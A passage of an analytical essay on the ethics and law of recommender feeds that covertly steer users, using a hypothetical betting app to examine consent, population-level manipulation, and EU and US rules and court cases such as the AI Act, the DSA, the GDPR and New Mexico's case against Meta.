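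Secrecy also leaves the operator free to reverse the feed's purpose. If the bookmaker offered more than the insurer, the app could go back to promoting betting, and users couldn't tell. *Power to Nudge* contains a related argument for more government nudging: democratically controlled policies can often limit companies' power to nudge people in opaque and uncontrolled ways. This supports a public campaign against gambling, but not a secret one, which voters couldn't control. Even openness may not be enough, since *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice* argues that passing Rawls's publicity test doesn't necessarily make a nudge acceptable.

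Kant thought that no outcome, however good, could justify using someone merely as a means. Many philosophers find this too strict, and would accept using one person without their agreement to save a million others from a nuclear attack. On this more moderate view, people have a strong claim against being used, which a greater good can occasionally outweigh. That might excuse a feed that secretly steers users in an emergency, when an open one would fail, but it wouldn't excuse a secret feed that works only somewhat better than an open one.

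### When consent isn't enough

Some deals are wrong even when both sides understand them and agree. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a rich man offers to pay for a poor woman's children to attend excellent schools if she becomes his personal slave. He takes unfair advantage of her poverty, even though he doesn't deceive her or threaten to make her worse off. The law sometimes reflects this idea, for instance when gambling debts are unenforceable.

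Addiction raises a similar problem. A man who can't stop gambling might read the betting app's notice and turn the steering on. He was informed and he agreed, but the operator is profiting from a desire he may wish he didn't have. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), which is about social robots, takes the strong position that someone under hidden influence hasn't consented if the decision wasn't really theirs, however well informed they are.

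This objection is correct, but it doesn't undermine the five-premise argument, which is only that steering is wrong without consent and a stated purpose. Steering that has both can still be wrong, just as a contract can be unfair even if nobody was forced to sign it.

The operator could still reduce the problem. It could ask people about steering between sessions, wait a day before turning it on, and turn it off immediately on request. It could also remove autoplay and endless scrolling, since people don't need either to enjoy football clips. But if most of the bookmaker's profit came from customers who couldn't stop, the arrangement would be unfair even if they had consented.

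### Power over a whole population

So far, the argument has been about what an operator does to one user. Benn and Lazar think most of the problem lies at the level of society. They study "automated influence", the use of AI to collect and analyse people's data and then target them with messages, products or content meant to shape their behaviour. This includes ordinary recommenders as well as targeted advertising. They argue that complaints about privacy, exploitation and manipulation are each stronger when they concern society as a whole than when they concern one user.

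Benn and Lazar don't think users have a natural right to sole control of the records of their behaviour, because users and platforms produce those records together. Refusing to share the records may also do little to protect privacy. Benn and Lazar cite an estimate that a model can learn to make sensitive predictions about everyone from data on as few as 20% of people. If 200,000 of the betting app's million users shared everything, the other 800,000 might gain hardly any privacy by sharing as little as possible. Their only real protection would be to avoid the service, and Benn and Lazar argue that consent has no moral force when people have no reasonable alternative. They think the deeper problem is that companies now have a reason to record everything, which gives whoever holds the records too much power over everyone else.

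They define exploitation as taking advantage of a large imbalance in knowledge, power or resources to get terms that the other side would otherwise reject. A single user has a weak complaint, because one person's data is worth almost nothing. They compare it to one piece of a priceless jigsaw puzzle, where many people own copies of each piece and someone else has to pay to assemble it. Getting a free app in return for a piece doesn't seem unfair. But together, users have produced something extremely valuable that a few companies control, and the public can't decide how to share the profits or what research to do with the data.

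Their analysis of manipulation is the most relevant to the betting feed. They count an influence as manipulative if it undermines someone's ability to choose in ways that advance their own goals, whether or not it is hidden. They think such influence is worse when it is more likely to succeed and when the person ends up with a much worse option. Online advertising rarely has much effect on any one person, so they consider most individual cases fairly minor. But small effects on individuals can add up to a large effect on a group, which they call "stochastic manipulation".

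The betting feed's effect on the average user is only 0.3 percentage points, far too small to count as controlling them, but it adds up to 3,000 extra accounts. Small effects can also matter in politics. Facebook's messages at the 2012 election raised turnout by an estimated 0.24 points. If a platform showed such messages only to a million supporters of one party, it might produce 2,400 extra votes, enough to decide a close election.

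Benn and Lazar also argue that a manipulator wrongs someone less when the attempt was unlikely to succeed. They think a successful attempt can't be very much worse than a failed one with the same odds. Suppose a manipulator tries a weak trick on 26 people and it works on one. If that success were as serious as a trick that was certain to work, the 25 failures would be nearly as serious too, which seems absurd.

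The weak point is the claim that successful and failed attempts to steer users are morally so close. Many people think a reckless driver who kills someone has done something far worse than an equally reckless driver who gets home safely. The low odds of steering any one user also look less like an excuse when the operator repeats the attempt a million times and has measured the result. Those odds would be little comfort to a man who lost his savings because of the feed.

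If Benn and Lazar are right about power, then neither consent nor stated purpose can settle whether a feed is acceptable. Even if every user of the betting app read the notice and turned the steering on, a few people could still shift the behaviour of a million. People who have never used the app would also have a complaint if, for instance, it affected an election in which they voted.

Ordinary personalisation would also lose some of its moral advantage. An operator that ranks by taste has much the same records and models as one that steers, and could quickly add a bookmaker's fee to the ranking score, so its users depend on its goodwill. The betting feed would still be worse because its operator actually uses this power against its users' aims, but both operators would need to justify having it.

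They propose that societies decide together how companies may use such systems, instead of leaving it to each user. They acknowledge that an authority strong enough to control automated influence would itself be very powerful, whether it was a company or a government. Their analysis is compatible with the individual complaint, so the football fan can object both that the operator deceived him and that nobody should have been in a position to do this to a million people.

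### Reducing people to measurable traits

A broader criticism applies to personalisation even when nobody steers the user. Machidon (2025), in *Beyond Algorethics*, argues that recommenders inherently reduce people to what a system can measure, treating each user as behavioural data from which a function computes a recommendation. Paolo Benanti, an adviser to the Vatican on AI, introduced the term "algorethics" for building ethical principles into algorithms. Machidon considers this necessary but not sufficient, because a recommender with a better objective would still use the same reduced picture of the person.

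The philosopher Lawson makes a related criticism in *Simone Weil, the attention economy, and the annihilation of autonomy*. Lawson draws on Weil's idea that real attention means recognising oneself in another person, and argues that feeds replace such attention with a hollow substitute.

Another complaint is that feeds are unfair because they predict what someone will do largely from what similar people have done. Brown discusses the philosopher Casey Doyle, who compares relying on algorithms to learn about our own minds with judging defendants by the groups they belong to. In both cases, people feel entitled to be treated as exceptions.

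Brown replies that learning what similar people like can help us understand ourselves. He cites Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending series and music with lesbian or bisexual themes. She used the recommendations to question herself rather than accepting them as proof. But people may misunderstand why they are seeing something. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim whose feed is full of posts for conservative Muslim women because of the neighbourhood she lives in. She concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative and starts to avoid her relatives. Explaining why she was shown the posts would have prevented the mistake.

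Reducing someone to measurements isn't always disrespectful. A tailor does it to make a coat that fits. It becomes a problem when the measurements leave out what matters most, as they easily can in a feed. Suppose the football fan has promised his wife that he won't gamble. The app records every time he pauses on a tipster, but it has no record of the promise. Even a feed that ranks purely by taste might show him more tipsters, and he might open a betting account as a result. Once he tapped "not interested", though, ranking by taste would no longer favour tipsters, whereas ranking to increase betting still could.

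## What the law forbids, requires and leaves open

No statute in the European Union or the United States specifically bans the hypothetical recommender. Its operator would have to satisfy several rules, which depend on how much harm the feed does, how old its users are, what they have agreed to, or what the operator has told them. The betting feed breaks some of these rules fairly clearly, while a feed that secretly steered adults towards buying something harmless, such as language lessons, would break fewer.

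Gambling also has its own licensing and advertising rules, which vary by country. They wouldn't protect anyone whose feed steered them towards something else.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, comes closest to a ban on manipulation by recommenders. A regulator has to establish five things:

| Element | The betting feed |
|---|---|
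| The operator uses an AI system | Yes |
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Probably, since the operator hides why it chose the clips |
| The aim or effect is to materially distort behaviour, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision | Arguably |
| People take a decision they would not otherwise have taken | Yes, about 3,000 of them |
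| This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | For some account holders |

The Act doesn't mention recommenders, but West, Novelli and colleagues point out in *Recommender Systems as Commercial Speech* that the Act's definition of an AI system is probably broad enough to include them.

The articles of the Act don't define "manipulative". The European Commission's 2025 guidelines describe manipulative techniques as ones that undermine people's autonomy and free choice, which is close to Benn and Lazar's account. The guidelines also cover systems that learn such techniques in training, even if nobody intended it. Because the ban applies to either the aim or the effect, a regulator wouldn't have to show that a ranking model intends anything.

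The operator's best argument on the third element is that the feed changes the average user's chance of opening an account by only 0.3 percentage points, which hardly seems an appreciable impairment. A regulator could reply that the average is the wrong measure, because someone who would have refused if he had known about the fee opened an account only because it was hidden from him.

Harm is the hardest element to prove. The Act's preamble describes significant harm as an important adverse effect on someone's health or finances. If new account holders lose an average of $300 in their first year, most individual losses probably don't meet that standard. But an operator that creates 3,000 extra gamblers can expect some to lose far more than they can afford. The ban also covers harm to a group, so a regulator might argue that the total loss of $900,000 is significant. The ban almost certainly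 wouldn't cover the feed selling language lessons, however manipulative it was.

A second ban in the same article covers AI systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. It also applies only where there is distorted behaviour and significant harm, but it doesn't require a manipulative technique. It fits the woman whose feed steers her towards a loan while she is behind with her rent, but it doesn't obviously fit a man who is lonely late at night, because loneliness isn't one of the listed vulnerabilities.

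### Rules for platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms in the EU, has three relevant rules that don't require proof of significant harm:

- *Deceptive design*: platforms may not design or run their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise impair their ability to decide freely.
- *Recommender parameters*: platforms must explain in plain language the main criteria their recommenders use, why these matter, and how users can change them.
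- *Feeds without profiling*: platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must offer a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on a profile of the user.

The betting app has a million users, too few for the third rule to apply. If the company that runs it has fewer than 50 employees and a turnover of no more than €10 million, the first two rules don't apply either, because the DSA exempts small companies from them, even when their apps steer a million people.

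The ban on deceptive design would still leave a larger operator some freedom. It is unclear whether the choice of videos is part of an "interface". A hidden "unsubscribe" button plainly is, but the decision to show a comedian before a tipster may not be. The ban also excludes practices that EU consumer law or data-protection law already covers.

The second rule would make it hard to leave out the fee, since the fee is one of the main criteria for the ranking. But an operator could probably comply by listing "expected revenue from partners" among its parameters, without mentioning betting. Even the third rule wouldn't necessarily stop the steering, because a feed that doesn't use profiles can still show the bookmaker's videos to everybody.

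Very large platforms must also assess and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission relied on these duties in its preliminary findings about TikTok's autoplay, infinite scroll and recommender. A company can respond to preliminary findings before the Commission makes any final decision.

### Consent and purpose in data-protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) may be harder for the operator to avoid, although it doesn't mention manipulation. The hypothetical recommender records how each user responds, so in practice it always uses personal data.

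Under the principle of purpose limitation, a company must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not later use it in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. Suppose the betting app collected people's viewing histories to find videos they would enjoy, and its staff then used them to sell betting accounts. The second purpose is probably incompatible with the first, because the two have little to do with each other, users wouldn't expect the new use, and it could cost them money.

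An operator might try to avoid this by listing "marketing" as a purpose from the start. European data-protection authorities advised in 2013 that such a phrase is usually too vague without more detail. This comes fairly close to requiring a stated purpose, although it applies to how the data is used, not to the goal of the feed.

The GDPR sometimes lets companies use personal data without consent, on the basis of their own legitimate interests. But in a 2023 case about Facebook, the EU's Court of Justice held that these interests did not justify using people's data for personalised advertising without their consent. It also held that users must be able to refuse uses of their data that the service doesn't need without losing access to the service, though the company may charge an appropriate fee for a version without those uses. In principle, a boy who needs an app for his football club's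 messages could therefore refuse the steering and still receive them.

Where the GDPR requires consent, it must be free, specific, informed and unambiguous, and as easy to withdraw as to give. Consent given by ticking a box marked "optimise my feed as you see fit" is neither specific nor informed. But if the football fan agrees to a clear request to use his viewing history to promote a bookmaker, the GDPR does much less to restrict how the feed then uses cliffhangers or times its clips.

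### Hidden advertising and the Digital Fairness Act

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 already forbids companies from hiding their commercial intent where this is likely to affect the average consumer's decisions. It also bans companies from secretly paying for editorial content that promotes their products. The directive doesn't require serious injury, so it applies even when the secretly promoted product is, for example, language lessons.

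But the Directive is easier to apply to one advert than to a sequence. The tipster's video with a link to the bookmaker is plainly a promotion. The comedian's sketch doesn't mention the bookmaker, and the bookmaker hasn't paid for that clip. Every video might look innocent on its own, because the system steers users by choosing which videos they see. A regulator could still treat the sequence as one practice, since the Directive's definition includes a "course of conduct". But the sequence is different for every user, and only the operator has a complete record.

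On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed replacing the Directive with the Digital Fairness Act. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the proposal would extend the ban on manipulative interfaces to every trader with an online interface. The ban would then cover small companies and practices that the DSA excludes. The Commission could itself investigate some widespread infringements and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, and the new rules would start to apply 12 months after the law entered into force.

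Two smaller changes would affect feeds. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the first would explicitly count continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision". A company that manipulated people into watching for longer could therefore break the law even if those people bought nothing. The second would broaden the test of vulnerability to include circumstances grave enough to impair someone's judgement, which could help the woman who is behind with her rent.

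In its impact assessment, the Commission favoured a general ban on personalised adverts that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but the article on personalised advertising doesn't contain one. The article bans adverts based on profiling only when the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the person is a minor, or when the profile uses sensitive data, such as data about health.

The proposal also covers addictive design. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) says that this proposal and the KIDS Act, which the Commission had proposed shortly before to protect children online, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term in their operative provisions. *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that users would be able to switch off addictive features. This would help people who watch longer than they want to, but it might not affect the betting feed,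 which can profit from short visits and may have no addictive features to switch off.

### American cases about children

The most direct American case against the betting feed would come from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against companies that deceive consumers. Under its long-standing policy, leaving something out is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable people about a matter that affects their decision. The FTC applies the same approach to adverts that look like ordinary content. The policy protects adults and doesn't require proof of injury. The agency can also act against unfair practices that cause substantial injury, which can be a small loss to each of many people.

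The major cases of 2026 were mainly about children and addiction. A Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harming a young woman's health by designing their services to be addictive. In June, a judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026).

Platforms often defend themselves with Section 230, a federal law that protects them from liability for what their users post. On 10 August, a federal appeals court rejected an attempt by Google, Meta, Snap and TikTok's owner to use this defence to stop thousands of addiction lawsuits, according to CBS News' *Social media addiction lawsuits against Meta and TikTok can proceed, court rules*. The ruling let the cases continue but didn't decide whether the companies had harmed anyone.

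A trial of claims by 29 states against Meta began in California the following week. It ended early, on 26 August, when the states announced a $17 billion settlement covering 47 states. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Meta agreed to daily time limits and pauses for children, no push notifications during school hours, stronger age checks, and limits on features such as "like" counts. The sum is about a month of Meta's 2025 revenue. Because the case settled, the jury never decided whether the designs were unlawful.

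### What the New Mexico court ordered and refused

In New Mexico's case against Meta, a jury found 75,000 violations of the state's law against unfair practices and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million. The jury had to count the people under 18 who used Meta's platforms because they weren't properly informed of the risks, or who would not have used them if they had been. This criterion is close to Dougherty's test for when failing to disclose something invalidates consent.

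A judge then decided whether Meta had also created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with rights that everyone shares. The widely reported $567 million comes from this claim. *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), from New Mexico's First Judicial District Court, requires Meta to put the money into a fund for dealing with the harm over five years, with $420 million set aside for treatment. The payment is neither a fine nor compensation. IAPP's *New Mexico decree treats social media as a digital superfund site* compares it to paying for an environmental clean-up.

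Meta's lawyers introduced the comparison with pollution. They argued that a court can make a factory stop its emissions but can't shut it down or tell it what to produce. The judge agreed, and in his version the platforms are the factory, the posts and adverts are its products, and psychological harm and sexual exploitation are the pollution.

He therefore refused much of what the state wanted:

- *Algorithms*: he ordered no changes to how Meta recommends content. He called the state's requests "vague and aspirational" and thought they would probably violate free-speech law and Section 230.
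- *Autoplay and infinite scroll*: he found that these contribute to addictive use but left them alone, because they affect how platforms present content and because a ban would have applied to Meta and not its competitors.
- *An independent monitor*: he thought the proposed monitor would have had to invent the standards as well as check them.
- *Stricter age checks*: he concluded that federal privacy law prevented him from making Meta collect more data from young children.

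A New Mexico judge has ordered Meta to limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram, or about three hours a day. Meta must also hide "like" counts from them by default, stop most notifications at night and during school hours, and regularly show screens about risks and safety tools. These measures apply only in New Mexico, and Meta has said it will appeal (PBS, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*).

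The judge held that Section 230 didn't prevent the state from suing over the design of the platforms, but he thought it would probably prevent him from ordering changes to their most important design feature. Arvind Narayanan, an expert witness, had testified that Meta could optimise its recommendations for other goals, such as education, or ask users more often what they value. The order included neither change. If another court applied the same reasoning to the betting feed, it might make the operator pay for gambling addiction treatment but leave the bookmaker's fee in the ranking formula.

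### The free-speech defence

California has tried to regulate feeds directly. Its law SB 976 bars platforms from giving minors "addictive feeds", meaning feeds based on their past behaviour, unless a parent consents. It also limits a minor's default feed to an hour a day. Meta, TikTok and YouTube argued that choosing what goes into a feed is speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution.

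On 5 August 2026, the federal judge Edward Davila refused to block the law while the case continues, because he thought the companies were unlikely to win. *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he called a personalised feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". By his reasoning, showing someone cat videos because a model predicts they will watch doesn't express the company's opinion of cats, but removing posts about self-harm does express a value, so the First Amendment may protect it.

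The next day, the New Mexico judge refused to order changes to Meta's algorithms, partly on free-speech grounds. The two decisions don't strictly conflict. Davila was ruling at an early stage on a statute that applies to many companies, whereas New Mexico's attorney general wanted a court to make one company redesign its product. But together they leave uncertain how far the First Amendment protects the ranking of a feed.

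Davila's argument fits ordinary personalisation better than the betting feed, which reflects its users but which the operator has also skewed towards a bookmaker. The operator might therefore claim that its feed does express a message, namely that people should open betting accounts. This would probably not help it much, because such a message is an advert. American courts give commercial speech less protection than other speech, and none if it is misleading.

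West and colleagues want lawmakers to treat most commercial feeds this way. They distinguish moderation, which conveys a platform's values, from curation, which predicts what will hold a user's attention. They compare curation to arranging an anthology by the authors' surnames, which tells readers nothing about the editor's views. They also cite a 1989 Supreme Court case about Tupperware parties, in which the court treated the speech as commercial even though the sales pitches were mixed with other conversation.

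The argument seems too broad if it is applied to every feed that carries advertising. Newspapers also choose stories partly to attract readers and sell adverts, and American courts don't treat their articles as commercial speech just because of that. The argument is much stronger for the betting feed, because its operator earns money when a particular transaction takes place.

### User choice and doubts about causation

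Operators can also argue that people are free to leave or change their settings. Lawmakers partly accept this, which is why many rules require options and notices. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the EU's proposal still leaves too much of the work to users. An off switch protects only people who find it and know why they might want it. SB 976 gives minors stronger protection because personalisation is off until a parent agrees. But a parent who agrees to personalisation hasn't necessarily agreed to betting clips, and the law doesn't require the platform to ask about them separately.

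Doubt about causation is a more serious defence. In New Mexico, Meta's experts testified that studies haven't definitively shown that social media harms mental health. The state relied partly on an analysis of a 2023 survey, which adjusted for other factors and estimated that 21% of the state's 11- to 17-year-olds with a mental health concern would not have had it without social media. A survey of this kind can't fully rule out that unhappiness leads teenagers to use social media more. The judge found the state's evidence as a whole more convincing, and under New Mexico law a cause need only contribute significantly to the harm. He reduced the fund to allow for other companies' share of the harm.

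Even if the 21% figure is exactly right, a typical child in that group would have had a 79% chance of developing the problem anyway. That would be a weak basis for one child's claim, but a state can sue over the total harm across the group.

Of the betting feed's 8,000 new account holders, 3,000 opened accounts because of the steering. Without further evidence, the chance that it caused any one of them to do so is 37.5%. A man suing alone usually has to show that his claim is more likely true than not, so he would probably lose unless his own viewing records were unusually revealing. A regulator with the operator's A/B test could prove that the steering led to 3,000 extra accounts without identifying anyone who opened one. For this kind of steering, the power to demand a company's test results may matter more than the right to sue.

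### Steering adults without serious injury

The table compares the betting feed with one that secretly steers adults towards language lessons. Both operators are assumed to be large enough for the DSA's rules to apply.

| Rule | Depends mainly on | Betting feed for adults | Secret promotion of language lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act's ban | Manipulation and significant harm | Possibly covered | Almost certainly not |
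| DSA's recommender rules | Disclosure and available options | Covered, but a vague notice may be enough | The same |
| GDPR | Purpose, and often consent | Covered | Covered |
| EU law on unfair practices | Disclosure, and an effect on decisions | Covered, though the innocent clips are difficult | The same |
| FTC's policy on deception | Disclosure | Probably covered | Probably covered |
| SB 976 | Age and parental consent | Not covered | Not covered |
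| American addiction lawsuits | Injury and causation | Only if someone is seriously harmed | Not covered |

The rules behind the largest recent payments in the United States would therefore not cover the language lessons. Older rules would cover them, and these are mostly about whether a company is honest about what it uses people's data for and whether it admits that it is selling something. None of them clearly requires an operator to tell each user what the feed is trying to get them to do.

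The Commission's impact assessment does count smaller harms. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, it estimates that the new measures could prevent €13.7 billion of consumer harm a year, including the value of lost time. That is about €30 per person in the EU, far too little for most people to sue over.

### Regulating recommenders like tobacco

In 2026, the US Surgeon General recommended that technology companies remove features designed to maximise screen time, including autoplay, infinite scroll and recommendation algorithms. A less drastic proposal from the same year is modelled on the rules for cigarettes, which shops in many countries must keep out of sight until a customer asks for them. Platforms would have to leave personalised recommendations off by default, even for adults. Users could turn them on in the settings after reading a warning about addiction and mental health.

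This would take much of the burden off users, and it doesn't require proof of injury. But the comparison with tobacco is imperfect, because a recommender also helps people find things they value. The New Mexico judge heard months of evidence about harm and still found that Meta's platforms provide a valuable service.

The proposal also targets personalisation, though the problem with the betting feed is the bookmaker's fee. The football fan would learn nothing about the fee from a warning about addiction, and once he turned on recommendations to get better football clips, the operator could steer him as before. A narrower rule would let platforms rank by taste but forbid them to factor in any payment for a target behaviour unless the user had asked them to. Inspectors would need access to the reward and the training records to enforce this rule, since they couldn't reliably detect the fee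 by watching the videos.
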